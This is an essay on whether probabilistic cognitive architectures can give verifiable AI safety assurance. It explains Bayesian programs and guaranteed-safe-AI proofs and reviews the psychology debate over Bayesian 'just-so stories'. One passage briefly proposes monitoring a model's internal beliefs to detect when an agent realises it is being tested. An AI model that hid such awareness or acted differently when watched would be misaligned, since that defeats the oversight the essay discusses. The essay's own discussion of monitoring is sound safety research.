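# Can probabilistic cognitive architectures give real safety assurance, or only explanations after the fact?

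## What these systems are and what would count as assurance

A probabilistic cognitive architecture is a design for an AI agent in which beliefs, goals and planning are separate, explicit parts connected by probabilistic inference. The name draws on two older lines of work, cognitive architectures and probabilistic programming. Cognitive architectures are attempts to model thinking in general as one explicit computational structure. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) begins its short history of them with Soar (1987), which reasons by if-then rules, followed by ACT-R (1998), in which rules interact with memory and attention. Probabilistic programming is the practice of writing uncertain models of the world as computer programs. Potapov (2016), in *A Step from Probabilistic Programming to Cognitive Architectures*, proposed using it to build cognitive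 architectures, and *Toward an Idiomatic Framework for Cognitive Robotics* (2021) put probabilistic programs at the centre of a framework for robots.

Probabilistic cognitive architectures are attractive for safety because an outsider could inspect an agent's beliefs and goals directly. Critics of Bayesian psychology doubt that this inspection would be worth much, because they think models of this type can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. To judge who is right, we need to know how these systems work and what "assurance" would have to mean.

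### Bayes' rule, programs and agents

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose a household robot has to bring its owner either the tea or the coffee. She drinks tea on 20 mornings in 100 and coffee on the other 80. She fills the kettle on 90% of tea mornings, and on 30% of coffee mornings, when she makes instant. Today she fills the kettle. Out of 100 mornings, 18 are tea mornings with a full kettle and 24 are coffee mornings with a full kettle, so the probability of tea is now 18 in 42:

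P(tea | kettle) = P(kettle | tea) × P(tea) / P(kettle) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The 0.2 is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. The 0.9 is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The 0.43 is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. Coffee is still more probable than tea, even though a full kettle is three times as likely on a tea morning as on a coffee morning, because tea had a much lower prior.

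Those few numbers already make up a generative model, which is an explicit account of how the data are supposed to arise, including unobserved causes (here, what she wants to drink). *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a much larger one, an "intuitive physics engine" by Battaglia and colleagues. It guesses the uncertain properties of a scene and the forces on it, simulates each guess, and combines the outcomes to predict people's judgments.

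A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices and so defines a generative model, which a user can then condition on observations. The robot's model looks like this:

```
program morning():
    goal = "tea" with probability 0.2, otherwise "coffee"
    if goal is "tea":  kettle = true with probability 0.9
    else:              kettle = true with probability 0.3
    return goal, kettle

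belief = infer(goal, from morning(), given kettle is true)
action = the action with the highest average utility under belief
```

The crudest way to carry out the `infer` line is to run the program a thousand times, discard every run in which the kettle stays empty, and count the rest. About 420 runs survive, 180 of them with tea. This works for the kettle example but quickly becomes impractical for harder problems. Potapov gives a tiny example in Church, an early probabilistic language: pick a whole number from 0 to 9 at random and keep it only if adding 5 makes 10. Even for this simple sum, the method discards nine runs in ten. He thinks the real problem is making inference efficient, not designing the architecture. Efficiency also matters for safety because practical systems approximate the posterior, and a guarantee about the exact posterior carries over only with a further argument about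 the size of the error.

The last line of the program makes it an agent. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong drink −1. Asking her is worth 0.2, because it always works but is a nuisance. Before the robot takes the kettle into account, fetching coffee has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot fetches it. Afterward, the expected utility falls to 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14, which is less than 0.2, so the robot asks.

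Short, legible programs of this kind can still be wrong. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, discuss a textbook example in which Alice wants to meet Bob, who has left his phone at home. Each of them picks the first of two bars 55% of the time. The usual program draws Alice's choice at random and conditions on Bob being in the same place, which sends Alice to the first bar with a probability of about 0.6. But if she wants to meet Bob and he favours the first bar, she should go there every time. The program conditions on a future event as though Alice had already observed it. Tolpin and Dobkin find a related mistake in a published model of pursuit and evasion. If Alice wants to avoid Bob, the same mistake makes her pick the second bar 55% of the time and expect to escape him always. That policy would succeed only about half the time, and always going to the second bar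 would do better. Safety engineers worry about agents like this, which are certain of a plan that often fails. Writing the model as an explicit program did not prevent the error, but it let two outsiders find it by reading.

### The difference from a network trained end to end

In a neural network trained end to end, a single optimisation adjusts all the weights until the outputs score well. No weight is designed to represent a goal or a belief. Something that works like a belief may still form inside the network, but researchers have to search for it and may misinterpret what they find.

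The designer of a probabilistic cognitive architecture builds and labels its parts. The system in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) consists of a program describing how a person with limited foresight plans, a separate description of the environment in a standard planning language, and an inference algorithm that connects the two. An engineer who thinks the environment description is wrong can replace it and leave the rest alone. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that designers should engineer an AI system's understanding of its user and the world instead of hoping that it emerges from training. It also acknowledges that an inaccurate model can lead such a system to pursue the wrong goals or break safety constraints. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further and argues that people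 can prove useful properties of a world model only if it is symbolic or conventional software, not a neural network.

Few recent systems are that pure. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, have a language model write the probabilistic program. Given a vignette about a canoe race, for example, the language model translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge (stronger athletes tend to row faster), sketches which variables depend on which, and writes the full program. Candidates are scored at each stage and the best one is kept. Standard Bayesian inference then answers the questions, so the reasoning inside the program is coherent by construction, but there is no such guarantee for the choice of program. Wong and colleagues assume that a small selection of background knowledge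 can stand in for all of it, and that the program can stand in for the selection. If the language model leaves out an injury that matters, the inference will still be correct for the program as written, but the program will misrepresent the race.

A system described as "transparent" may therefore be transparent only in part. In the hybrid designs, a reader can inspect the program and check the inference without knowing why the network wrote that program rather than another.

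### Three roles for a Bayesian model

People who argue about "Bayesian AI" often have different objects in view, because the same equations serve in three roles.

A Bayesian model can be the mechanism that produces an agent's behaviour. The kettle robot, for example, stores the posterior as a number in its memory and uses it to select an action, so changing the program changes the behaviour.

The Bayesian part can also be the agent's model of people. Tan's *Research Statement* describes an assistant called CLIPS that works out what a person is trying to do from their actions and words together. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, CLIPS infers that they want three of each. If no plates are out, it stays uncertain and can ask. Its model of the person can be wrong even when all the assistant's code runs as intended. CLIPS also uses a language model inside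 the probabilistic program to estimate how likely a sentence is given a plan.

Finally, a probabilistic cognitive architecture can be a description that a researcher fits to a mind or a neural network from outside. The claim is then that a human brain or a language model behaves as if it were built out of priors and likelihoods, though nobody built it that way. Wong and colleagues' system is a working reasoner, but they also tested it as an account of how people reason, and it matched human judgments better than language models alone did. That match is evidence about people, but it gives no reason to think the system is safe, since people make mistakes and a system that copies them well will copy their mistakes.

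Language models have become the main testing ground for descriptions of this last sort. Many researchers had proposed that a model shown examples in its prompt does something close to Bayesian inference on them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When the order of the data carries no information, as with patients in a randomised trial, a Bayesian's forecast for a later patient must not change on average if the forecaster first invents some patients in between and conditions on them, because the invented patients add no information. Falck and colleagues checked this requirement, called the martingale property, on simple synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that it held over short runs of invented data but that the forecasts drifted over longer ones, and concluded that the hypothesis was false.

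Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that result and ask instead how much the violations reduce predictive accuracy. With 256 examples of a binary sequence in the prompt, and a small correction to keep any probability from reaching zero, the excess loss over an exact Bayesian was 0.020 bits per prediction for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for one with 14 billion. They also scored a non-Bayesian rival that just predicts the frequencies seen so far, and the language models were closer to the Bayesian, most clearly when examples were few. This claim is weaker, but it could also have failed, because the excess loss could have been large or the rival could have been the closer match.

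In two papers, how closely language models followed Bayesian updating depended on whether they reasoned step by step and how long the interaction lasted. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without step-by-step reasoning diverged from the correct posterior after a few observations. With reasoning switched on, they came much closer, and in some cases matched it almost exactly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found roughly Bayesian updating that deteriorated as interactions grew longer. This is a problem for safety because an agent that runs for days operates far beyond the short exchanges in which the Bayesian description fits best.

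### Assurance and the post hoc story

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, defines assurance broadly as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended. It separates verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). Judging a particular design requires a narrower definition, so here assurance means a stated safety claim with stated assumptions and a check that is open to outsiders and possible for the system to fail. A developer's private confidence does not qualify, and neither does a test that every system would pass.

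A post hoc story is an account that is fitted to behaviour already seen and would have fitted different behaviour equally well. A crash investigator's finding that a bolt sheared is not a post hoc story, even though she makes it after the event, because it would not fit a wreck in which every bolt is whole. Much good science is neither a post hoc story nor assurance. For example, Falck and colleagues ran a test that could have failed, but they did not claim that any system was safe.

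Assurance itself comes in kinds that differ a good deal in strength, and the kettle robot can illustrate them.

One kind of assurance is a proof about a program. With the utilities above, fetching a drink has a higher expected utility than asking only if the robot gives that drink a probability above 0.6. Simple algebra shows that this holds for every prior and every likelihood. The proof is as certain as any, but it covers only what the robot does with its probabilities.

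Another is a bound on a probability under assumptions. If the numbers in the program match the owner's habits, then whenever the robot fetches a drink without asking, the chance that it is the wrong one is below 0.4. Suppose a guest comes to stay who drinks tea four mornings in five. On a morning when the robot has seen nothing yet, it will fetch coffee and be wrong 80% of the time. The proof is still valid, but the bound doesn't hold for the guest because the program's numbers don't match the guest's habits.

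The last is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The model implies that about 43 of the next 100 mornings with a full kettle will be tea mornings, and a count of 80 would be overwhelming evidence against it. Testing predictions like this is how we learn that a guest has arrived, but the tests cover only the conditions under which someone made observations.

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues named the most ambitious version of this programme guaranteed safe AI and defined its three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For the robot, the world model is the program `morning()`, the specification might be "at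 most 40% wrong drinks when fetching without asking", and the certificate is the algebra.

The certificate is a proof only "relative to the world model". The safety claim that people care about is a bound that depends on the world model being good enough, and a record of accurate predictions does not by itself show that it is. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that errors can also enter through the observations, the memory, the scoring of plans or the execution of an action, and can persist when the system updates itself. Validation also remains open, because no proof can show that 40% was a sensible limit.

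### An easy case and a borderline one

Suppose a robot of unknown design fetches someone tea, and an engineer explains that it must have thought the person probably wanted tea. If it had fetched coffee, she would have inferred that it thought coffee likely, and if it had asked, that it placed a high value on asking. Her explanation is post hoc because she can choose the beliefs and utilities after watching, so they can fit any of the three actions. She could use the same equations to provide assurance by publishing the program and its numbers beforehand, along with the claim that the robot never fetches a drink when the probability that the person wants it is below 0.6. Anyone could then run the code or check the algebra, though the assurance would cover only how the robot fetches drinks.

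*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) presents a harder case. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict sequences from a random process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of those sequences would assign a probability to each hidden state at each moment. Because the three probabilities sum to one, each such belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form an intricate fractal that can be calculated from theory before examining the network. Shai and colleagues then searched the network's 64-dimensional internal activity for a two-dimensional projection that matched the fractal, and found one.

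A search through 64 dimensions can turn up many patterns, so the strength of the result depends on the controls. When the researchers fitted the view on 20% of the data, it still showed the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the picture collapsed to a point in the middle. In a second process, some distinct beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network that tracked only the next symbol could merge them. The network kept them apart. Distances between its internal states closely followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly followed the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later derived how the transformer's architecture should distort the pattern in its intermediate layers, and confirmed the prediction.

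This is a Bayesian description of a system that nobody built to be Bayesian. It is clearly not a post hoc explanation, but it is not assurance either, because it includes no safety claim. Someone could try to add one, such as that a monitor reading these internal beliefs would detect when an agent has worked out that it is being tested. Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal in advance because they wrote the hidden process themselves. The obstacle is that nobody has the hidden process for a model trained on internet text, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.

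## The objection that a Bayesian model can fit any behaviour

An engineer who can decide what a robot believed after watching it act can explain anything it does. Several psychologists think much of the Bayesian work on the human mind has the same fault. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis make this criticism most bluntly in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), whose title alludes to Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots.

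A Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood and a utility function (the value of each outcome), and the modeller has to choose them. Bowers and Davis argue that the modeller can alter these choices in many arbitrary ways to account for whatever data come in. If people had behaved differently, different choices would have fitted that behaviour too, so a good fit is weak evidence that people think in the way the model describes. Bowers and Davis call the models unfalsifiable for this reason, and add that these models rarely predict data better than simpler non-Bayesian theories do.

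Matt Jones and Bradley Love had published a related critique in 2011. Hahn's *The Bayesian boom* (2014) summarises their main complaint, that Bayesian models have too few constraints because their builders generally measure neither the environment nor the mental processes at work. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis (not Bowers's co-author) then supplied detailed case studies in 2013. They also worried about which tasks researchers pick. In memory, word learning, physical intuition and several other areas, they contrasted a report of near-ideal performance with experiments in which people do badly.

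### Why one action fits many beliefs

Suppose a woman sees dark clouds and takes an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss if it rains, and carrying the umbrella for nothing is a loss if it stays dry. A Bayesian who wants the smallest expected loss takes the umbrella when

prior odds of rain × likelihood ratio of the clouds × loss ratio > 1

The prior odds are the probability of rain divided by the probability of no rain, before she looks outside. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often dark clouds appear on rainy days than on dry ones. The loss ratio is how many times worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella for nothing. Here are three women who would all take one:

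| | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Loss ratio | Product | Belief in rain after seeing the clouds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 1/9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Bea | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Ann and Cat both carry an umbrella on a cloudy day. Ann thinks it rains one day in ten but treats clouds as strong evidence of rain. Cat expects rain every other day, treats clouds as weak evidence, and minds a wet coat no more than a useless umbrella. Someone who sees only the umbrella learns that the prior odds of rain, multiplied by the strength of the evidence from clouds and by how many times worse a wet coat is than a useless umbrella, come to more than 1. That observer could explain the umbrella with either Ann's beliefs and preferences or Cat's.

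Watching them for longer helps, up to a point. Before they look out of the window, the likelihood ratio drops out, and the products are 2/9, 2/3 and 1. An observer could then raise the stakes, say by giving each person a suit that rain would ruin, and see how high the stakes must be before each one takes the umbrella. She could also find the likelihood ratio by comparing mornings with and without the view of the clouds. But the prior odds and the loss ratio are still multiplied together in every choice. To separate them, the observer has to set the losses herself, for instance with bets for money, or learn the beliefs some other way. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer people's goals from their actions.

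This freedom is limited if the numbers must stay fixed. Someone who takes the umbrella under dark clouds must then also take it under darker ones that are stronger evidence of rain. If they leave it at home on the darker day, no setting of the numbers fits both choices. The modeller can fit both only by changing a number between the two days or by adding something to the model.

### A probability table that explains nothing

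Probability theory does little to limit what a modeller can add to a model. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (Davis, 2013) gives an example with one conclusion and six pieces of evidence. A person might have any of 64 combinations of the evidence, each with its own probability for the conclusion, and the axioms allow these 64 probabilities to take any values between 0 and 1.

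Davis then invents an experimental subject who does not know that all Roman Catholic priests are male. The experimenter shows photographs of male priests one at a time and asks how probable it is that all priests are male. The subject answers 10% before seeing any photographs, 90% after one, 90% after two, and 10% after three or more. Davis can make these seemingly nonsensical answers rational by giving the subject beliefs about the experimenter. The subject believes that the experimenter will almost certainly show exactly two photographs if all priests are male, and almost certainly show none if they are not. In either case, the subject believes there is a 1.23% chance that the experimenter will show more than two.

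In 10,000 such experiments, the claim would be true in 1,000 and false in 9,000. When it is true, the experimenter stops at two photographs in 988 cases and shows more in 12. When it is false, he shows none in 8,889 cases and more than two in 111. The first photograph rules out the 8,889 cases, leaving 1,111, and the claim is true in 1,000 of those, or 90%. The second rules out nothing. The third rules out the 988 cases, leaving 12 in which the claim is true and 111 in which it is false, so the probability that it is true falls back to about 10%.

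Every answer now follows from Bayes' rule, but the table of beliefs contains seven numbers that Davis could set freely, and he used them to reproduce four answers. He concludes that the table has no advantage over a plain list of what the subject said. He says published models sometimes tend towards this arbitrariness, but he does not accuse them of going this far.

Models that look much more reasonable can also disagree completely. One natural prior for the priests assigns 10% probability to "all are male", 10% to "none are", and spreads the rest evenly over the fractions in between. After 11 photographs of men, the probability that all 400,000 priests are male is 60%. An equally simple prior treats the sex of each priest as an independent coin flip. Under this prior, the 11 photographs give us information only about the priests they show, and the probability that all the others are male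 stays practically zero until almost every priest has appeared. The coin-flip prior is absurd for priests but about right for the claim that every baby born in Brazil last year was male, where the first prior is absurd. People know which prior to use because they know about priests and babies, and neither model contains that knowledge. Davis admits that he thought about what people would answer and then designed priors to match, and he suspects that most modellers would do the same.

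### Films, poems and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, seem at first to escape the objection, because they took most of their priors from public records. They asked 208 undergraduates, and then another 142, to extrapolate from a single number. For example, students predicted the total takings of a film that had made $10 million so far, or the length of a poem from which a friend had quoted line 5 as a favourite. Other questions were about life spans, film running times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, the reigns of pharaohs, time on hold to a box office, and the length of marriages. Each student answered five questions, and the number given varied between students (for films, from $1 million to $100 million).

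For the film question, the prior was the distribution of total takings over 5,302 real films. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed, as they did throughout, that we are equally likely to come across a thing at any point in its course. If T is the final total and t the amount so far, the probability of t is 1/T for any t up to T. The model's prediction is the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to be above or below.

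The shape of the prior determines the form of the prediction. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the model predicts roughly 75 for a man of 18 and for a man of 39. Film takings follow a power law, with many small earners and a few enormous ones. If the prior is proportional to T^−γ, multiplying by 1/T gives a posterior in which the chance of a total above T is (t/T)^γ. Setting that to one half gives

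predicted total = 2^(1/γ) × t

For films the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $6 million so far should end at about $9 million, and one that has earned $40 million at about $60 million. The reigns of pharaohs are distributed so that the best prediction is the present length plus a constant.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the marriage question because 52% of the students answered "forever". On five of the remaining eight questions (life spans, running times, film takings, poems and terms in the House), they judged the students' median answers indistinguishable from the ideal predictions, and for cakes the answers were close. They tuned no parameter to get these matches. The results also counted against one Bayesian theory. Some statisticians had proposed an all-purpose prior for problems of this kind, under which the best guess is always double the number given. The best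 guess for an 18-year-old's life span would then be 36 years, which did not match the students' answers.

The last two questions show the difference between checking a prior and inventing one. The students overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other undergraduates for the typical length of a reign, and the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. With a prior based on that answer, the model adds about 12 years to a reign in progress instead of 6 or 7, and it matches the students well. This change was made after the fact, but the number came from a separate group, so the revised model could still have failed to match. For time on hold there was no agreed distribution to consult, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum tried three families of prior, adjusted each to the students' answers, and kept the one that fitted best. They were open about this and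 presented it as a way of discovering what people believe, but the same fit cannot also be evidence that people predict hold times well.

Marcus and Davis challenged the part of the model that nobody had measured, the assumption that we come across things at a random point. An online collection of favourite passages showed that people mostly choose the first or last line of a poem, and the last about twice as often as the first. If a friend's favourite is line 5, there is a good chance that the poem ends there. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody heard a running total as low as $10 million. With a realistic likelihood, the ideal predictions for films are lower, and the students' answers are too high. Marcus and Davis also objected to a graph that plotted the total length of the poem, because the total includes the lines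 already known to exist. When they plotted only the lines still to come, the fit was visibly looser.

These criticisms weaken the claim that the students' answers were "optimal" more than they weaken the rest of the finding. Griffiths and Tenenbaum applied the same simple assumption to every question and did not adjust it to fit particular results. The assumption was false for poems and films, so the students' answers to those questions were not ideal. But their answers took a different form for life spans than for films, as predicted from the measured distributions. Nobody asked the students whether they shared the modellers' assumption about random points, so that remains unknown.

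Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei found another gap when they reanalysed the study in 2008. The model matched the median of many students' answers, but they showed that a group could produce such medians if each student remembered only two examples of the thing in question and applied a simple rule to them. This account also fitted the spread of individual answers better than one in which each student knew the whole distribution. A group's median answers can therefore match an ideal Bayesian model even when no member has an accurate prior.

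The data themselves are solid. In *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), the psychologist Michael Frank compared the original results with a replication by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers and another from his own class, and found that even the precise numerical values agreed. Frank builds Bayesian models himself. In one of his studies, an ideal model of how people pick words out of continuous speech fitted well only if it received between a tenth and a hundredth of the speech that people had heard. He attributed this to "memory limitations", and says that nearly all his work on statistical learning has included a similar parameter that he could adjust until the model matched the data.

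### Falling towers and balance beams

Critics' other frequent example is the "intuitive physics engine" of Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013). As Marcus and Davis describe it, people looked at computer images of randomly generated towers of blocks and judged whether each tower would fall, and in which direction. According to the model, people apply Newton's laws correctly but see the position of each block with a small random error. Its predictions were close to people's judgments. The modellers chose the bell-shaped form of the error on theoretical grounds and tuned its size to the data afterwards.

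Tuning one number gives the model little freedom to fit towers that are all different, so the fit is better evidence than Davis's table of priests. A more serious problem appeared when Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which works by the same physics. Suppose a beam has three equal weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 2 on the right. The turning forces are 3 and 4, so the right side goes down. If a person misjudges the position of each stack with a typical error of a tenth of a unit, the model gets this wrong about three times in a thousand. Yet children and many untutored adults just count the weights and say "left". Adding noise to the model does not fix this, because random errors that are equally likely in either direction can at worst make it wrong half the time, whereas someone who counts weights gets this beam wrong every time.

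This result counts against the claim that Bayesian models can fit any behaviour, because no value of the model's tuned parameter could fit what people do. A modeller could still fit the behaviour by giving people a prior belief that distance doesn't matter, but that would be a new model with an assumption added for that purpose. The beam result does support the charge of selective reporting, which Marcus and Davis compare to leaving failed experiments in a file drawer. They concede that the people who judged the towers were MIT undergraduates, who may well do better on beams than most people.

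### The framework and the models

The defenders' main reply relies on this difference between one model and the general approach. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions to account for a specific phenomenon, from a framework, which is a set of tools for building models. Experiments can refute a model but cannot directly refute a framework, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. Scientists keep a framework while it leads to correct new predictions and abandon it when its models need constant patching.

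Griffiths and colleagues accept that Bayesian models have many adjustable parts, but deny that these models have more than the alternatives. The builder of a neural network model of reading chooses its architecture, learning rule and training set. Such models usually make a word's starting activation proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, only because that fits how quickly people recognise words. A Bayesian modeller has to state the prior explicitly, which makes the arbitrary choices easier to see. Griffiths and colleagues also complain that Bowers and Davis compare the Bayesian approach with no specific alternative framework. They deny that the aim was ever to show that people are optimal, a hypothesis to which they give a prior probability of zero.

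Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), reply that they never said Bayesian models had more free parameters than others. They had stressed the flexibility of Bayesian models because people often assume they are less flexible than others. They agree that the real test of the framework is whether it is productive, and that comparing models is the way to find out. In their view, such comparisons are rare and often use a straw man as the rival. Griffiths and colleagues had listed several comparisons, including one between a Bayesian account of visual search and seven non-Bayesian alternatives.

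Bowers and Davis also argue, in a point that still holds after the whole exchange, that even a successful model gives little support to its particular prior and likelihood, since another pair might do just as well. They cite a Bayesian model of reading in which the reader decides whether a string of letters is a word by comparing it with imaginary non-words stored in memory. A later version replaced that mechanism but kept the claim that readers are nearly optimal, which suggests that the claim never depended on the details of the mechanism.

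Some Bayesian research has claimed that people are close to optimal, as the critics say. Rahnev and Denison (2018) contrast defenders' denials that they claim optimality with several published statements that human perception is close to the Bayesian optimum. Griffiths and colleagues, who defend the models, acknowledge that the everyday-prediction study was one of the rare cases that did argue for optimal behaviour.

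*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) is a separate reply to Marcus and Davis. The main concrete issue was how an agent turns its beliefs into a choice. In a communication game by Frank and Goodman, people saw three objects and bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely beforehand, and the word is "blue". Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers use each word in proportion to how specific it is. A speaker who means the blue circle then says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, while one who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, so the listener should put 60% on the blue square. If speakers always choose the most specific word, a speaker who means the blue circle never says "blue", and the listener should put 100% on the blue square.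 Marcus and Davis showed that the published model fitted people's bets almost perfectly, while a version with the stricter rule, which is standard in decision theory, fitted far worse.

In their rejoinder, *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis concede that Goodman and colleagues had consistently used the proportional rule in their work on communication. The concession matters because a rule carried over from earlier studies was not picked to suit the new data. But Marcus and Davis maintain that the wider field is not consistent. Some models select the most probable answer, some select answers in proportion to their probability, and the everyday-prediction study used the median. Two studies of how people predict a bouncing ball used different rules, one of them with four parameters tuned to the data. The published model of an experiment on how babies generalise about squeaky toys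 had four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 that were about equally plausible, and more than 7,500 Bayesian models that a theorist could have justified equally well. Goodman and colleagues had answered the general criticism by saying that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis", which Marcus and Davis regard as sidestepping the problem.

### How much of the objection is left

Everyone agrees that modellers choose the parts of their models, but they make those choices after seeing the data only in some studies. They did so for the waiting-time prior, the size of the error in the block towers and Frank's memory parameter. They did not for the film and life-span priors, or in an experiment by Harris and Hahn in which people had to work out where a body lay from the testimony of unreliable witnesses. The task in that experiment gave the prior probabilities, so the modellers had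 nothing to adjust.

The claim that other choices would have fitted other behaviour needs the same care. Hahn separates vagueness from flexibility. A vague theory leaves it unclear what would count against it, while a flexible model makes different predictions at different settings but a definite one at each. Her example is John Anderson's Bayesian model of how people sort objects into categories. It has a parameter c, between 0 and 1, that governs how readily a new category forms. After n objects, the prior probability that the next one starts a new category is

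(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

In Anderson's rational model of categorisation, the parameter c is the prior probability that two objects belong to the same category. After ten objects, the prior probability that the next one belongs to a new category is about 1% if c is 0.9 and 47% if c is 0.1, so the model is very flexible. It can still be falsified, because researchers ran it across the range of c, compared it with rival models, and found that some of them did better.

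A Bayesian framework can fit any behaviour if its user may add beliefs without limit, but most Bayesian models cannot once their builder has written them down. A good fit is still weak evidence to the extent that the builder adjusted the model to the data or ignored plausible rivals. Readers have to judge this for each study, though the marginal likelihood offers one way to penalise a model for its flexibility. Psychologists have also tried to limit the builder's choices by appealing to the time and effort that thinking takes.

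### When the prior is in the code

The critics were writing about minds whose priors nobody can read. When an agent is built as a probabilistic program, someone writes its prior into the code before it runs. If Ann, Bea and Cat were programs, an inspector would not have to guess which of them had taken the umbrella. She could read 1/9, 9 and 2 in Ann's source code and check whether a post hoc account of Ann's beliefs was right.

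This has practical value because programs that agree in every test can behave differently later. All three act alike whenever there are dark clouds. On a morning with the blinds down and stakes a quarter higher than usual, the products are about 0.28, 0.83 and 1.25, and only Cat takes the umbrella. A tester who had tried only cloudy mornings would not have predicted this, but someone who read the code would. She could also check Ann's assumption that it rains one day in ten against the weather records. Marcus and Davis ran this kind of check on favourite lines of poetry, and they could do so because Griffiths and Tenenbaum had written their assumption down.

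A prior that anyone can read may still be a bad one. Davis's coin-flip prior is short, clear and consistent with the axioms of probability, but an agent that used it could never generalise. If a safety monitor treated every valve in a factory as an independent coin flip, it could observe a thousand valves of the same make fail and still not raise its estimate of the chance that the next one would fail.

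A developer can fix the prior before the agent runs and still have chosen it after seeing data. Suppose a company tests its umbrella program on 500 recorded mornings, adjusts the numbers until every decision comes out right, and then freezes and publishes the code. Customers can read the exact prior, but the 500 correct decisions are weak evidence about the next morning, for the same reason that the waiting-time prior was weak evidence about people on hold. An outsider needs to know when the numbers last changed and how the program performs on mornings the developer had not seen by then.

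The objection still applies in full to any part of the program that describes a person. The code may specify exactly which prior and utilities the agent attributes to its owner, but nobody programmed the owner's actual prior and utilities, and the agent can infer them only from what she says and does.

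## Whether limits on thinking constrain the models or loosen them

Some defenders of Bayesian psychology try to narrow the modeller's choices by asking what a mind has the time and memory to compute. They call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time and computation, even though saving effort causes some errors. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned this idea into a method for building models. The journal published it with 25 commentaries and a reply. Much of the exchange concerns whether limits on thinking rule models out or just give the modeller something else to adjust.

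### The best strategy that a mind can run

The idea comes from artificial intelligence. In the 1990s Stuart Russell and colleagues defined a program as bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to a person who has to make a judgment or a choice. In simplified notation, the resource-rational strategy is the one that maximises

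E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

over all the strategies that the person's brain can carry out. E stands for the average over the situations that the person is likely to face. The cost is what the same time and attention would have been worth if she had spent them on something else. The set of available strategies matters as much as the cost. A brain might be able to count and to recall memories, for example, but not to apply Bayes' theorem.

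Standard decision theory ignores the effort of thinking and puts no limit on the strategies a person can use. Suppose someone who hopes to win at least $5 can choose among seven gambles, and every payoff of the second one lies between $5.50 and $9.75. In standard theory, she should examine all seven. If the effort of thinking counts, it can be better to take the second gamble and ignore the rest. Working this out herself would take more effort than it saved, but Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already given her a good rule.

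Psychologists call such rules heuristics, and they have described so many that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use. Resource-rational analysis is supposed to derive the heuristic from the problem. Lieder and others did this in 2017 for bets on the colour of a ball, where participants had to click on each payoff to see it. A computer searched for the best strategy when the stakes were low and one colour was much more likely than the others. It found a rule that nobody had described, which was to look only at the payoffs for the most likely colour and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people used this rule specifically in the kind of problem where it worked best. This is good evidence because the rule was derived before people were observed using it.

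People do not always do so well, and their shortfall can be measured, so the standard does not simply fit whatever they do. In simple visual tasks, they collect more evidence before deciding than the best strategy would. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, and their steps matched the best strategy about 55% of the time.

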